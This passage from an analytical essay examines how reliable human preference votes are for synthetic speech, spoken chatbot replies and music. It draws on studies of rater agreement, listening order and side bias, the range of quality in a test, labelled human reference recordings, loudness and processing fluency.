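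The ICC also can't separate noise from taste here. Each rater scored each reply only once, so the remaining variance includes both lasting preferences and momentary slips. An ICC can be low because raters give most replies similar scores, rather than because they disagree. In a follow-up test, 22 listeners heard the earlier conversation read aloud in one voice before they judged the replies, and the single-rater ICC fell to .032. Ten of the 22 had given nearly every reply a similar score, which left few differences between replies for raters to agree on.

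### Reading a reply and hearing it

Broukhim and colleagues then averaged each group's ratings to find the winning reply to each prompt. The listening and reading panels picked the same winner on 53 of the 100 prompts, about as often as expected by chance. The researchers conclude that votes on written replies may be a poor guide to which replies people want to hear. When developers convert a text dataset to speech and keep the votes, they often assume that the votes still apply.

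The 53% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Broukhim and colleagues split a single panel into random halves on subsets of 30 prompts, and the halves picked the same winner only 54% to 56% of the time. Two full panels should agree somewhat more often than two halves, but even two panels that both listened would probably have disagreed on many prompts.

The panel ICC of .81 covers all 200 replies, and raters can agree that the replies to one question are better than the replies to another without agreeing which of two replies to the same question is better. Only agreement about replies to the same question helps to pick a winner. A single listener's ratings matched the whole panel's winner about 60% of the time, and part of that match was automatic because her own ratings counted towards the panel's average. The ICC of .81 therefore overstates how much agreement to expect in pairwise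 votes.

A statistical model of the individual ratings gives better evidence that listening changes preferences. The difference between the reading and listening groups varied in size and direction across prompts by more than the scatter among raters would explain, though it had no consistent direction overall. Winners changed on 68% of the 40 prompts that made sense only with the earlier conversation, and on 35% of the others.

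Some of the reversals have plausible explanations. When a user asked for an interesting fact about fish, one reply gave three facts and the other gave one. Readers scored the longer reply 82.2 and the shorter one 47.8, while listeners gave them 58.2 and 90.7. In another case, a reply recommended something to watch and then added an invented continuation of the conversation. Readers could skip the extra text, and scored both replies about the same. Listeners had to sit through it, and gave that reply 33.7 and the other 75.2. These are among the three largest differences out of 100, so chance has probably exaggerated them.

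Both readers and listeners rated longer replies higher, though length helped about 40% more in text than in audio. When listeners chose A or B rather than a tie, their ratings of the two replies differed by 27.9 points on average, compared with 41.7 for readers. A developer who converts ratings to votes by counting any gap under 30 points as a tie would therefore discard many of the listeners' real preferences. The difference between listeners and readers shrank with a livelier voice, so part of it may come from hearing every reply in the same flat delivery.

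### Why agreement rates are hard to compare

Many studies report agreement as a simple percentage. Broukhim and colleagues cite 73% to 77% for text summaries, 63% for chatbot replies and 60% for music. The music figure comes from *MusicRL* (2024), an early project that used people's preferences to train a music generator. More recent figures for music and speech range from about 32% to 86%, but they measure different things.

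| Study | What counts as agreement | Reported rate | Rate expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MusicRL* | Two raters prefer the same track | About 60% | 50% if there are no ties |
| Ma and colleagues | A new vote matches the original vote | 75.2% | About 50% |
| Huo and colleagues | One listener matches the majority of three, herself included | 85.8% | 75% |
| Zhou and Wu | Two listeners give the same one of three answers | 31.9% | About 34% |

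The second row comes from *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which introduces CMI-Pref, a set of 4,027 music comparisons. Annotators judged all 500 pairs in its test portion again, and their choice of the more musical track matched the original label 75.2% of the time. Guessing produces 50% agreement when the two answers are about equally common, so 75.2% is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance and 1 when everyone agrees, was accordingly .504. Where several annotators had happened to judge the same pair during the original collection, they agreed 72.4% of the time, for an alpha of .447.

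How often raters agree depends partly on which pairs they compare. CMI-Pref draws on 23 generators, from early open models to recent commercial ones, and most people will agree about a pair in which one track is plainly worse, so this doesn't show that musical taste became more uniform between 2024 and 2026. Broukhim and colleagues had an AI model rate the same replies and sorted the prompts by the gap between its ratings of the two. One human listener matched the panel's winner 76% of the time where the gap was largest and 52% of the time where there was almost none. The ICC depends on the material too. With the same listeners, it was .312 for all 100 prompts, .285 for one subset of 30 and .173 for another.

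For speech, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *SpeechCritic*, had Japanese listeners who also understood English compare two Japanese readings of a line with an English original. Three listeners judged most pairs, with no ties allowed. On average, a listener agreed with the majority 85.8% of the time, a measure Huo and colleagues themselves describe as mildly optimistic. Each listener's own vote helps form the majority, so even three people voting at random would match it 75% of the time on average; they would be unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise. Of the test pairs with three votes, 160 were unanimous and 116 were split, which means that any two listeners agreed 72% of the time on average, close to the figures for CMI-Pref.

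*Beyond Prompt Adherence* (Zhou and Wu, 2026) reports much lower agreement among ten listeners. When two listeners rated naturalness on a five-point scale, they gave the same score 31.9% of the time and came within one point 76.3% of the time. If they had picked scores at random, with all five equally likely, those figures would be 20% and 52%. The listeners therefore probably agreed to some extent, though real listeners rarely use a scale so evenly.

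In another test, the same listeners heard two altered versions of a voice and said which was closer to the original in naturalness, or that they noticed no difference. Exact agreement was again 31.9%. Given how often listeners chose each of the three answers, chance would produce about 34%. Agreement on loudness was higher, at 54.1%, but chance would produce about 55%, because 70% of the answers favoured versions chosen by the same selection method. The listeners may well have been right that this method preserved loudness better, but they agreed about individual clips no more than those overall shares would predict.

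Win rates depend on how ties are counted. In one comparison in *MusicRL*, a tuned model won 65% of the time, tied 22.1% and lost 12.9%. Leaving out the ties raises its win rate to 83%.

A panel can identify the more popular of two songs even when any two raters agree only 60% of the time. If opinion split in the same proportion on every pair of songs, that rate would mean about 72% of people preferred the more popular one. A majority of nine raters would then pick it about 93% of the time. In practice, some pairs divide people evenly, and adding raters won't settle those.

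### When the same listener rates a voice twice

Lavan and Sutherland (2024), in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, collected the repeat ratings that most of these studies lack. In their first experiment, 245 German speakers listened to 84 people saying "Guten Morgen" and rated each voice from 1 to 9 on one of eight characteristics, such as age, attractiveness or trustworthiness. They rated all the voices in random order, then rated them all again, so the same voice rarely came up twice in quick succession.

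If each listener rates each voice twice, we can divide the variation further than in the formula above. Some voices get higher marks from nearly everyone, which is shared taste. Some listeners give higher marks to every voice, which may only reflect how they use the scale. If a listener rates one particular voice higher than others do both times, that is personal taste. Random differences between her two ratings are inconsistency.

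Shared judgement and personal taste contributed similar amounts to ratings of attractiveness, competence, trustworthiness and friendliness. Shared judgement clearly outweighed personal taste only in ratings of how masculine, old or healthy a speaker sounded. In a second experiment, 245 people in the UK rated 72 short clips of interviews with Canadian and Australian celebrities they were unlikely to know. Personal taste counted for more than shared taste in their ratings of attractiveness, dominance and trustworthiness. Lavan and Sutherland think the more natural and varied recordings gave listeners more to base personal impressions on. In both experiments, ratings of voices were generally less consistent than ratings of faces.

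This is the best evidence here that disagreement about voices partly reflects real differences in taste. If attractiveness works like overall liking, a ranking that averages many listeners discards individual taste about as large as the shared taste it keeps. But the participants were judging the speakers as people, not choosing a voice for an app. The whole task also took only five to ten minutes, so a preference that lasted from the first rating to the second might not last until the next day.

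Personal differences should matter less when raters check for errors. *Crowdsourced Multilingual Speech Intelligibility Testing* (2024) describes a test of how well 150 people could understand Spanish speech after compression. When 127 of them repeated the test, the results correlated at .87 with the first round. With 150 new people, the correlation was .86, so changing the listeners made almost no difference. These correlations compare group results, so they don't show how consistent each person was. Still, a company that only wants to know whether customers can understand a voice can probably use a different panel and get the same answer.

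### Whether a whole test gives the same result again

A company comparing two voices usually cares more about whether another panel would reach the same verdict than about any one rater. In *MOS vs. AB*, Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023) tested this at Google by repeating 113 listening tests from the previous year. Some were MOS tests of naturalness, and others were pairwise comparisons scored from −3 to +3. Each test used about 1,000 clips or pairs, each rated once. The researchers looked at cases where they could compare two systems either directly or by subtracting one MOS from the other.

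The direct comparisons repeated well, with a correlation of .975 between the original and new results. Differences between two separate MOS tests correlated at only .835. The MOS values themselves correlated at .956, so raters weren't using the scale haphazardly. The differences repeated less well because the systems being compared tended to be close in quality, and errors in two similar scores are large relative to the small difference between them. When the researchers paired systems at random, the correlation for MOS differences rose to .945. Developers usually want to compare systems that are close in quality, which favours direct comparison.

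The published standard errors were too small by a factor of 2.83 for MOS tests and 1.67 for pairwise tests, even though repeated runs correlated well. If the standard errors had been right, two runs of a MOS test would have differed by about 0.024 points on average, and two runs of a pairwise test by 0.029, but the actual differences were 0.068 and 0.050. Since uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of ratings, 1,000 MOS ratings gave only as much precision as about 125 independent ones, and 1,000 pairwise ratings as much as about 360.

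The usual formula is wrong here because it assumes that every rating comes from a different person. A generous listener gives higher scores throughout, and one who dislikes a particular voice will mark it down on sentence after sentence. If everyone in the divided group of 100 people described earlier voted ten times on the same pair, the 1,000 votes would provide no more information than the first 100. A common correction divides the number of ratings by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of ratings per listener and ρ is the correlation between ratings from the same listener. If 50 listeners give 20 ratings each and ρ is .2, their 1,000 ratings are equivalent to about 208 independent ratings.

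Camp and colleagues also tried resampling by rater. They drew listeners at random from the original panel, sometimes taking the same one more than once, and kept all of each listener's ratings together. They recalculated the score for each of 10,000 such draws to see how much it varied. This predicted differences of 0.069 for MOS and 0.045 for pairwise tests, close to what they had observed. When they shuffled the ratings among imaginary listeners, the estimates for MOS fell back to roughly their earlier level, which was too low, so the extra uncertainty came from real similarities among each person's ratings.

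Pairwise tests were less affected, probably in part because a generous listener favors both voices, which cancels out in the comparison. They also depended less on the number of listeners, so they are a better choice for a small panel. But a listener's lasting preference for one voice still affects her votes, so they aren't independent.

The error bars on the leaderboard for Askable Labs' *VOICE-H* come from resampling individual comparisons, so they don't account for each rater and each prompt contributing many votes. Askable Labs therefore also resampled whole raters and, separately, whole prompts. In both checks, Eleven v4's English leads of 2.0, 3.5 and 20.0 points over the next three models disappeared, though only the 20-point lead was large enough that a reader might have taken it seriously.

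The choice of prompts mattered at least as much as the choice of raters. When the analysts resampled prompts, the interval for the 2.0-point lead ran from −34.1 to 35.5, wider than when they resampled raters. Each session covered only one prompt, so leaving out a prompt also removes the votes of the raters who judged it. Adding raters on the same 100 prompts would not remove all of this uncertainty.

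In French, Eleven v4 led Eleven v3 by 97.1 points, and resampling whole raters gave an interval of 62.5 to 135.7. With a lead of that size, the lower-rated voice still wins roughly a third of decisive votes.

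## Effects of order and of the other samples in the test

Listeners have to hear one clip and then the other, whereas readers can look back and forth between two written replies. By the time listeners vote, the second clip is fresh and they are judging the first from memory. Researchers call the tendency to favour the last sample the recency effect. The other samples in a test can also change a rating, because they give listeners a sense of what counts as good.

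### Hearing one clip after the other

Broukhim and colleagues presented their two replies one after the other, in varying order, and both readers and listeners rated the second higher. The coefficient for order was −2.61 on the 100-point scale (p = .012), with no detectable difference between audio and text (p = .73). The effect therefore seems to come from reading or hearing the replies one at a time. With text, researchers can avoid it by showing both replies at once.

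The coefficient of −2.61 means a gap of 2.6 points if the model codes the two positions as 0 and 1, but 5.2 points if it codes them as −1 and 1, because the coefficient is then half the gap. The 95% confidence interval, from −4.65 to −0.58, suggests the smaller figure, because it is about as wide as one would expect for the whole gap, given how much individual ratings scatter. An interval for half the gap would be about half as wide.

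The two replies were 27.9 points apart on average when listeners picked a winner and 3.9 points apart when they called a tie, so a 2.6-point gain from recency should matter mostly for pairs that are nearly equal. The second reply scored higher in four of five follow-up groups, by 1.2 to 3.3 points, and lower in the other, by 1.6 points. Each group had only 15 to 23 listeners, too few to tell whether the effect depends on the voice.

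In 214 of the 920 audio trials (23.3%), the listener replayed the first clip after hearing the second. The recency effect appeared despite these replays, though it might have been larger without them. It shrank by about 14% when the researchers controlled for how good each clip had sounded to the listener. One synthetic voice read all the replies, so a little of the second reply's advantage may have come from listeners feeling that it sounded better, even though the voice was the same.

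A similar bias appears in much simpler judgements. Van den Berg, Lindskog and colleagues (2017) showed people two sets of objects in succession and asked them to judge their number. Order affected the judgements in 88.2% of individual data sets, and in 87.3% of those, people tended to overestimate the second set. The size of the effect depended partly on the interval between the two sets. If votes on sound behave the same way, order could affect votes on five-second clips quite differently from votes on three-minute songs.

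Sometimes the first option has the advantage instead. Carney and Banaji (2012), in *First Is Best*, found that people were more likely to choose the first of two consumer items when they saw them in quick succession. *In the real world people prefer their last whisky* reports that both the first and the last options can have an advantage in longer sequences, though its own tasters favoured the last. Anyone running a listening test should therefore measure the effect of order in that test rather than assume its direction.

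### What a side is worth in VOICE-H

In VOICE-H, the right-hand sample won 53.9% of decisive votes even though the software assigned sides at random. This is unlikely to be luck, because even if a third of the comparisons had been ties, about 10,000 decisive votes would remain, and chance would rarely move the share by more than a point or two. Most raters presumably played the left-hand clip first, which would make this a recency effect, but some of it could come from a habit of clicking on the right.

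For two evenly matched voices, a share of 53.9% corresponds to a difference of ln(53.9/46.1), or about 0.156, on the Bradley–Terry scale, which equals 27 Elo points. By comparison, Eleven v4 led the next three models in Askable Labs' ranking by at most 20.0 points. The true figure is probably a little above 27, because many pairs in VOICE-H were not evenly matched, and the same effect changes fewer votes when one voice is clearly better.

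An analyst can estimate the advantage of a side together with the scores by adding one term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + δx)))

Here x is 1 when A is on the right and −1 when it is on the left, and δ is the advantage of being on the right. Suppose δ is 0.156 and voice A trails voice B by 20 Elo points, or 0.115 on this scale. A then wins 51.0% of the votes when it is on the right and 43.3% when it is on the left, so a test that always put A on the right would wrongly rank A above B. Averaged over both sides, A wins 47.2%, almost exactly what it would win if side had no effect.

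Askable Labs leaves out this term and relies on random placement. Eleven v4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS each appeared in about 1,630 comparisons. A randomly placed model with that many appearances will usually be on the right between 47.6% and 52.4% of the time, and being at the upper end of that range would raise its score by about 1.3 points. Random placement therefore removes nearly all the bias between systems. The remaining bias would matter only for small leads, such as the 2.0 points between those two models, which placement alone could produce if one model happened to be on the right more often and the other less often.

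The side a voice is on can still decide an individual vote. When two voices are evenly matched, swapping their sides moves one voice's share of the votes from 46.1% to 53.9%, so at least about 8 votes in 100 depend on the side. Over thousands of votes, these effects mostly cancel out. But VOICE-H has only one rater's answer for each pair on each prompt, so they can't cancel out when comparing two clips on a single prompt.

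Varying the order can also make raters seem to disagree when they don't. If two raters prefer the same reply but hear it in different positions, one answers A and the other B. Broukhim and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha from the letters and got .010 for audio and .031 for text, barely above chance. They attribute this to the varied order, which would keep the value near zero even if raters had no recency bias. Converting the letters back to replies before calculating agreement would avoid this problem.

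Zhou and Wu looked for a position effect and found almost none. In their 45-request test of which altered voice stayed closer to the original, the favoured selection method won 64.0% of judgements when its clip was in position A and 63.3% in position B, with ties included in the total. This supports their main result because the method's lead can't have come from one position alone.

This result is weaker evidence that order has no effect on listeners. The favoured method won 86% of the judgements that weren't ties, which left order little room to change the outcome. An effect as large as the one in VOICE-H would have made a difference of only about 4 percentage points between the two positions, which is within the sampling error of a study this size. These listeners also had the original voice to compare with, so they depended less on their memory of the first clip.

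The position of a pair within a session seems to matter less than the position of a clip within a pair. Broukhim and colleagues found no drift in ratings over 20 exchanges, even though raters got faster. In Zhou and Wu's study, the favoured method did about equally well early and late in the session.

### Juries that hear performers in turn

Skilled judges might resist the effects of order better than visitors to an arena, who have little at stake and usually no training. The Queen Elisabeth Competition in Brussels, one of the most prestigious contests in classical music, offers a way to test this. The competition explains in *The competition proceedings* that its candidates play before a jury over several rounds, in an assigned order from the first round onwards.

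In *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition* (1996), Flôres and Ginsburgh tested whether the order in which candidates played influenced their final ranking. They used results from 1951 to 1993, according to *Performance Order and Repertoire in Competitions*, a summary written for musicians. Candidates who played on the first day tended to rank lower than expected by chance, and those who played on the fifth day tended to rank higher.

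*Expert opinion and compensation*, by Ginsburgh and van Ours, uses the same contest to study pianists' careers. Pianists who succeed in it go on to do well, but this could be because the prize helps them or because they were better to begin with. To separate the two explanations, the researchers needed something that affects a pianist's result but is unrelated to ability. They used the order of appearance, which the organisers had assigned at random and which correlated with the results over eleven competitions.

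Random assignment makes this good evidence that order affects expert juries. It gives each pianist the same chance of a bad slot, but a pianist plays the final only once, so a bad slot can't be offset by later good ones, as it can be for a voice model in VOICE-H, which gets more than 1,600 draws. Glejser and Heyndels (2001), in *Efficiency and Inefficiency in the Ranking in Competitions*, argue that organisers cannot control every outside factor of this kind, so a ranking will differ from the one a fully informed jury would produce.

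The advantage of the fifth day is hard to attribute to recency alone. Unlike a visitor comparing two clips, a juror on the first day has to mark a performance before she knows how good the others will be, and she may hold back her highest marks in case someone better comes along.

### The range of quality in the test

Cooper and Yamagishi measured how much the other voices in a test affect the score that listeners give a synthetic voice on a rating scale. They started from an existing test of 187 systems, which included some human speech, and ran separate new tests with only the top 93, 46, 23 and 11 systems. The clips came from the same set each time, but new listeners rated them.

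When listeners heard only the top 11 systems, they gave many of the clips the lowest mark, "very bad", which none of those systems' clips had received in the original test. The score of one synthesiser from 2011 fell by 1.28 points on the five-point scale. It finished last among the synthesisers in the two smallest tests, so Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that its original ranking was unreliable. In each of the other new tests, though, at least one system's score fell by between 0.89 and 1.11 points.

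Listeners didn't fully spread their ratings across the scale. They still gave high marks more often than low ones, which was right for good voices. A professional audiobook narrator, one of five human entries in the smallest test, gained 0.15 points, the most of any system.

The narrower tests were better at telling good systems apart. Of the 55 pairs among the top 11 systems, only 2 differed significantly in the original test, but 25 did in the test with just those 11, which had a similar number of ratings per system. When bad voices are present, listeners apparently use much of the scale to separate bad from good and have little left for differences among the good ones.

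This makes published scores hard to compare over time. The text-to-speech system Tacotron 2 had a MOS of 4.53 in its original paper in 2018, 4.20 in a study from 2020 and 3.01 in results from 2022. The tests used different listeners, sentences and training data, so Cooper and Yamagishi caution against comparing the numbers directly. Still, one would expect such a decline if researchers kept testing the same system against better competitors. A company that tracks its voice by MOS could therefore see the score fall without any change to the voice.

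Adding a system to a test doesn't always change the other systems' scores much. Varadhan and colleagues added a stronger system to their Hindi test and a second copy of one already in it. The average scores of the three original systems moved by less than two points, and their order stayed the same. The two copies scored 69.0 and 68.5. The new system hardly changed the range of quality in the test, because it scored only about five points above the next best system and the test already included a human recording.

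Pairwise votes avoid most of this problem because they give the rater no scale to stretch. Cooper and Yamagishi describe a pairwise comparison as an extreme case of narrowing the range. But the problem returns when raters can choose an answer such as "both are bad", because a rater who has just heard two excellent songs may well reject a pair she would have accepted before hearing them.

### A labelled human recording

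Labelling a recording as the human reference gives every rater the same standard, which should make scores more consistent. Varadhan and colleagues suspected that it also leads raters to favour samples that imitate the reference, and tested this with 492 Hindi and Tamil listeners, who gave 246,000 ratings in all. In the ordinary MUSHRA test in Tamil, the human recordings averaged 85.2 and the best system, StyleTTS2, averaged 71.4. But when 15 listeners compared the two blind, they slightly preferred StyleTTS2, by 0.24 on a scale from −3 to 3.

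The researchers then repeated the test without the labelled recording, but kept the same recording hidden among the clips. They also ran both versions with 20 listeners per language who filled in a detailed scoresheet, counting faults such as mispronunciations and skipped words. The human recordings' lead over the best system shrank in all four comparisons, though by very different amounts.

| Test | Lead with a labelled recording | Lead without the label |
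|---|---|---|
| Hindi, ordinary | 16.5 | 7.6 |
| Tamil, ordinary | 13.8 | 2.1 |
| Hindi, scoresheet | 15.3 | 3.0 |
| Tamil, scoresheet | 5.8 | 4.9 |

In the ordinary Hindi test, removing the label raised the best system's score by only 1.1 points and lowered the human recordings' score by 7.8. In Tamil, StyleTTS2 gained 5.3 points and the recordings lost 6.5. Varadhan and colleagues conclude that the label unfairly penalises good synthetic voices, but much of its effect was to inflate the human score. A rater who recognises the hidden clip as a copy of the labelled one has an easy reason to rate it very highly.

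The researchers also cite a muffled copy of the human recording, included in the Hindi test as an anchor. It averaged 70.8, ahead of all three synthetic voices, which they take as a sign that raters reward resemblance to the reference. But the copy still beat all three, with 71.8, when no reference was labelled, so raters may simply have liked its natural rhythm and intonation. The label also can't explain why the Hindi recordings still led by 7.6 points without it, when blind comparisons had put the same system almost level with them.

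The ITU's rule for discarding raters who score the hidden recording too low adds to the label's effect. As Varadhan and colleagues applied stricter versions of the rule, average scores rose for the human recordings and fell for the systems, although the ranking of the systems stayed the same.

The human recordings in VOICE-H are unlabelled, so raters had no reason to prefer a voice for imitating them. This makes it a fairer test of which voice people like, but it doesn't measure well how faithfully a system reproduces a particular person's speech. Someone rebuilding a patient's lost voice would need to measure that, so they would want the human recording to be labelled.

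### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | What it corrects | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | Nearly all bias between systems | The effect on each single vote | Almost none |
| Each pair in both orders, with different raters | The remaining imbalance between systems | The effect on each single vote | Twice as many votes |
| Each pair in both orders, with the same rater | Also identifies votes that depend on order | Memory of the earlier answer | Twice the listening per rater |
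| An order term in the model | The remaining imbalance, without extra votes | Differences in the effect between people and pairs | A record of the order |
| Only systems of similar quality | Differences that a wide range hides | Scores that don't carry over to other tests | Less coverage |
| An unlabelled human recording | The pull towards one way of reading | Uncertainty about what a top mark means | A less stable scale |

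Counterbalancing means presenting each option equally often in each position. Counterbalancing every pair in VOICE-H would take 30,600 comparisons instead of 15,300. Keeping the total at 15,300 would mean cutting the prompts from 100 to 50, and the choice of prompts already added at least as much uncertainty as the choice of raters. For a ranking, randomizing the order and including an order term in the statistical model is more efficient. Presenting both orders makes more sense when individual votes matter. It is also practical with AI judges, which have order biases too but can repeat comparisons without fatigue.

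An order term works best if the site records which clip the listener played first, since a clip's side of the screen only approximates the playing order. Music Arena already logs when visitors press play and pause, so its operators could check whether the last track heard has an advantage, and whether that advantage shrinks when visitors replay the first one.

Requiring all listeners to replay the first clip would refresh their memory of it, but would also make it the last one they hear. It would also lengthen a task that already took Broukhim and colleagues' listeners more than two minutes per exchange. With clips of a few seconds, listeners can switch back and forth until neither is much fresher in memory than the other, as they do in a MUSHRA test, but this is impractical for whole songs.

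Broukhim and colleagues recommend collecting ratings on a continuous scale because, they argue, nobody can correct a binary vote for order afterwards. This is true of a single vote, but the order term can correct a large set of votes. Ratings record how strongly a listener preferred one clip, and an analyst can subtract the second position's average advantage from them. But ratings are also subject to the stretching of the scale that Cooper and Yamagishi measured. Collecting a rating of each clip and then a choice between them, as Broukhim and colleagues did, takes only a little longer than collecting either alone.

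Organisers can also publish a less exact result. Ginsburgh and Weyers (2013) found that the winners of film, book and music prizes often turned out to be no better than the other nominees. They suggest that juries choose about five candidates and reward them equally, without ranking them. Askable Labs partly did this by naming no single winner in English, although it still printed the scores in order.

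## Loudness, clean sound, familiarity and novelty

Random order evens out the advantage of being heard second, but not advantages that a clip has in either position. For example, if one company's clips are slightly louder than its rivals', the company may win votes without having a better voice, whichever clip plays first.

### What a louder clip gains

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about AI models that judge speech. It uses matched clips to measure how loudness and a few other features affect judgements. For comparison with people, 15 listeners with native or near-native English each judged about 30 pairs from a set of 60. They chose the clip with "better overall naturalness and speech quality" or called a tie. The table covers all 449 judgements and counts a tie as half a vote for each clip, so a rate of 0.5 means no preference.

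| Difference from the other clip | Pairs | Judgements | Preference rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 12 | 88 | 0.612 | 0.548 to 0.671 |
| More words, same meaning | 18 | 134 | 0.547 | 0.464 to 0.627 |
| Happy, not neutral | 15 | 112 | 0.407 | 0.326 to 0.488 |
| Sad, not neutral | 15 | 115 | 0.217 | 0.129 to 0.320 |

The louder clip was the same recording at about twice the amplitude, so the reading itself can't explain its lead. A rate of 0.612 corresponds to about 79 Elo points, nearly three times the right-hand side's advantage in VOICE-H. But the figure is based on only 12 pairs, and the low end of its interval corresponds to 33 points. The interval comes from resampling pairs rather than listeners, so it doesn't fully account for the tastes of these particular listeners.

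Some listeners may have picked the louder clip because the quieter one was too quiet to hear comfortably. Huo and colleagues set the quieter clips to −30 on a standard loudness scale, which put the louder ones at −24. They set the emotional recordings to −23. The experiment doesn't show whether clips another 6 decibels louder would get more votes, and at some point extra volume must start to reduce the votes.

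The wordier clips had the same meaning as the short ones. In one pair, the short clip was "Perth is used for other settlements worldwide" and the longer one gave the same fact in 16 words. People chose the longer versions slightly more often, but the difference could be due to chance. The AI judges clearly preferred the longer versions.

Sad readings lost heavily to neutral readings of the same sentence by the same speaker. This may be because sadness didn't suit the words, not because it sounds bad. Listeners had to judge naturalness, and a mournful voice could seem unnatural for a sentence like "One two three, where is your breakfast", which was in the collection. Happy readings also tended to lose, so a livelier voice doesn't always win, but this evidence is borderline. The interval just excludes 0.5, while the researchers' significance test fell short of the usual threshold.

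Loudness is the easiest of these features to control, and Artificial Analysis evens it out before anyone votes. But two clips with the same measured loudness may not sound equally loud. *Your perception of loudness bends to what you know* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which people tended to judge real words louder than nonsense words at the same volume, apparently because they knew the real words.

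### Why ease can pass for quality

Psychologists explain results like this by processing fluency, the ease with which someone perceives or understands something. *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, 2004) proposes that ease feels mildly pleasant, perhaps because it signals that recognition is going well, or that the thing is familiar and therefore unlikely to do harm. People seldom notice where the pleasure comes from, so they credit it to whatever they are looking at or listening to. A TTS Arena visitor who finds voice B slightly easier to follow than voice A would feel a little better while B plays and conclude that B is the better voice.

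In one experiment, people saw slightly blurred pictures of everyday objects, such as a desk or a bird. Just before each picture, an outline flashed on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. When the outline matched the picture, people recognised the object faster and liked the picture more. The outline changed only how easily people took in the picture, so the picture's content can't explain why they liked it more.

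Another experiment measured the pleasure more directly, with electrodes over the muscles people use to smile and frown. Pictures that were easier to process produced more activity in the smiling muscle within three seconds, well before anyone gave a rating. The frowning muscle showed no difference.

To test whether people credit this feeling to the picture, researchers played background music as another possible source of it. They told some participants that the music might affect their feelings about the pictures. Those participants did not prefer the easier pictures, which followed a related word, such as a lock after "key". Other participants were told that the music might affect how easily things came to mind, and they still preferred the easier pictures. People seem to base their judgement on the pleasant feeling, not on the ease itself.

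These experiments used pictures, but Reber and colleagues also describe some with music. Listeners who had heard tone sequences built on hidden rules later preferred sequences that followed those rules, including sequences they hadn't heard before, to ones that broke them. Another researcher blended several musicians' performances of a piece into an average, and listeners rated the result highly. Both findings suggest that people can like a new voice or song for its familiarity if it resembles what they already know.

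### Clean sound and opinions of the speaker

Walter-Terrill, Ongchoco and Scholl applied the idea to speech in 2025. According to Scientific American's *To Win Trust and Admiration, Fix Your Microphone*, more than 5,100 people each heard one short script from a speaker posing as a job applicant, a possible romantic partner or someone describing a car accident. Some heard a clear recording and others a tinny one, like a call through a cheap laptop microphone. Listeners rated the tinny speakers as less employable, attractive, believable and intelligent. The effect appeared with both human and synthetic voices. According to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *Best not to buy cheap audio gear*, the researchers had matched the recordings for how well listeners understood the words.

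*Replication of Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment* (Barnstone, 2025) repeated the job application experiment with a smaller sample, the original recordings and a preregistered plan. The original study had found that clear sound raised the applicant's chances by 0.35 standard deviations with a human voice and 0.43 with a synthetic one. Among the 217 people left after exclusions, the replication found a difference of 0.14, which was not statistically significant. Participants also said they understood the tinny version less well, which should have made a difference in ratings more likely.

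The replication doesn't refute the original study, because its interval runs from slightly below zero to about 0.4 standard deviations. Tinny sound probably does some harm to a speaker, but less than the original study suggested. The kind of voice mattered more in the replication, where the human applicant averaged 74 out of 100 and the synthetic one 59.

People also find it hard to discount sound quality even when they know it can bias them. *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews* found that better picture and sound raised candidates' employability ratings by 0.44 standard deviations across two experiments. In the second experiment, the difference was 0.47 even though participants had been explicitly warned about this bias. The experiments changed picture and sound together, so they don't isolate the effect of sound. Still, telling an arena's visitors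 to ignore background hiss would probably do little on its own.

This doesn't fit well with fluency theory, which predicts that people will set a feeling aside once they know its cause is irrelevant. Perhaps the warned participants knew about the bias in general but didn't notice it when watching a particular video. Or perhaps they took a poor connection as a sign that the candidate hadn't prepared, which would be a judgement about the person rather than an effect of ease of processing.

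### When difficulty is enjoyable

Ease alone doesn't explain what people like, since they don't prefer a single note to a chord, and many choose to listen to difficult music. Music without a home key is hard to remember and predict, yet some listeners love it. *Atonal Music*, a research review, suggests that repeated listening lets people anticipate some moments while others still surprise them, and that the surprise can be part of the pleasure. Musical experts also don't share novices' preference for typical chord progressions.

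Reber and colleagues reply that training makes complex music easier to follow, so an expert may be enjoying ease that a novice doesn't have. They add that people may discount ease when its cause is obvious, as with a very simple tune, and enjoy it most when something they expected to be hard turns out to be easy. Finally, experts may be judging a work's artistic value, which is separate from the pleasure it gives.

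Each reply is plausible, but together they could explain a preference for simple music, complex music or anything in between. The theory makes a firm prediction only when someone measures ease separately from liking. The experiment with the hidden outlines did this by timing how quickly people recognised each picture. A speech researcher could likewise time how quickly listeners repeat a sentence in each voice, then check whether the voices they repeat more quickly win more votes.

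Where researchers have measured how easy speech is to process, ease explains only a little of how listeners judge speakers. In *Exposure to nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort and improves social judgments*, listeners judged speakers as warmer and more competent when they understood them better or found them less tiring to follow, but these correlations accounted for only about 2% to 7% of the variation in the judgements. *Essentialist beliefs about accented speakers moderate the effect of processing fluency* found that listeners relied more on how hard the speech felt to process when judging whether to employ someone if they thought that an accent reveals a speaker's other qualities and that speakers could change it if they chose.

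### When clarity belongs to quality

A voice that reads out medicine labels should win votes for being easy to follow, because listeners mainly need to understand it. That ease biases a vote meant to measure something else. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the feature will still be present when people use the product as intended.

Loudness usually fails this test, because the listener can adjust the volume. Hiss in a synthetic voice passes it, because it will be in every sentence the system reads. VOICE-H's human speakers probably lost votes because of poor sound. That sound differs from the hiss, because it came from their microphones and isn't evidence of how well people talk. An organiser who wants to compare delivery alone would have to give the human and synthetic recordings the same sound quality.

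Broukhim and colleagues asked listeners to rate both the sound and the content of spoken chatbot replies. Replies rated higher for sound also tended to be rated higher for content, although one synthetic voice read them all. Either small differences in the audio affected opinions of the content, or people who liked a reply thought it sounded better. If a developer uses such ratings to train a chatbot in what to say, any influence from the audio is a bias, though it would be welcome in a vote on voices.

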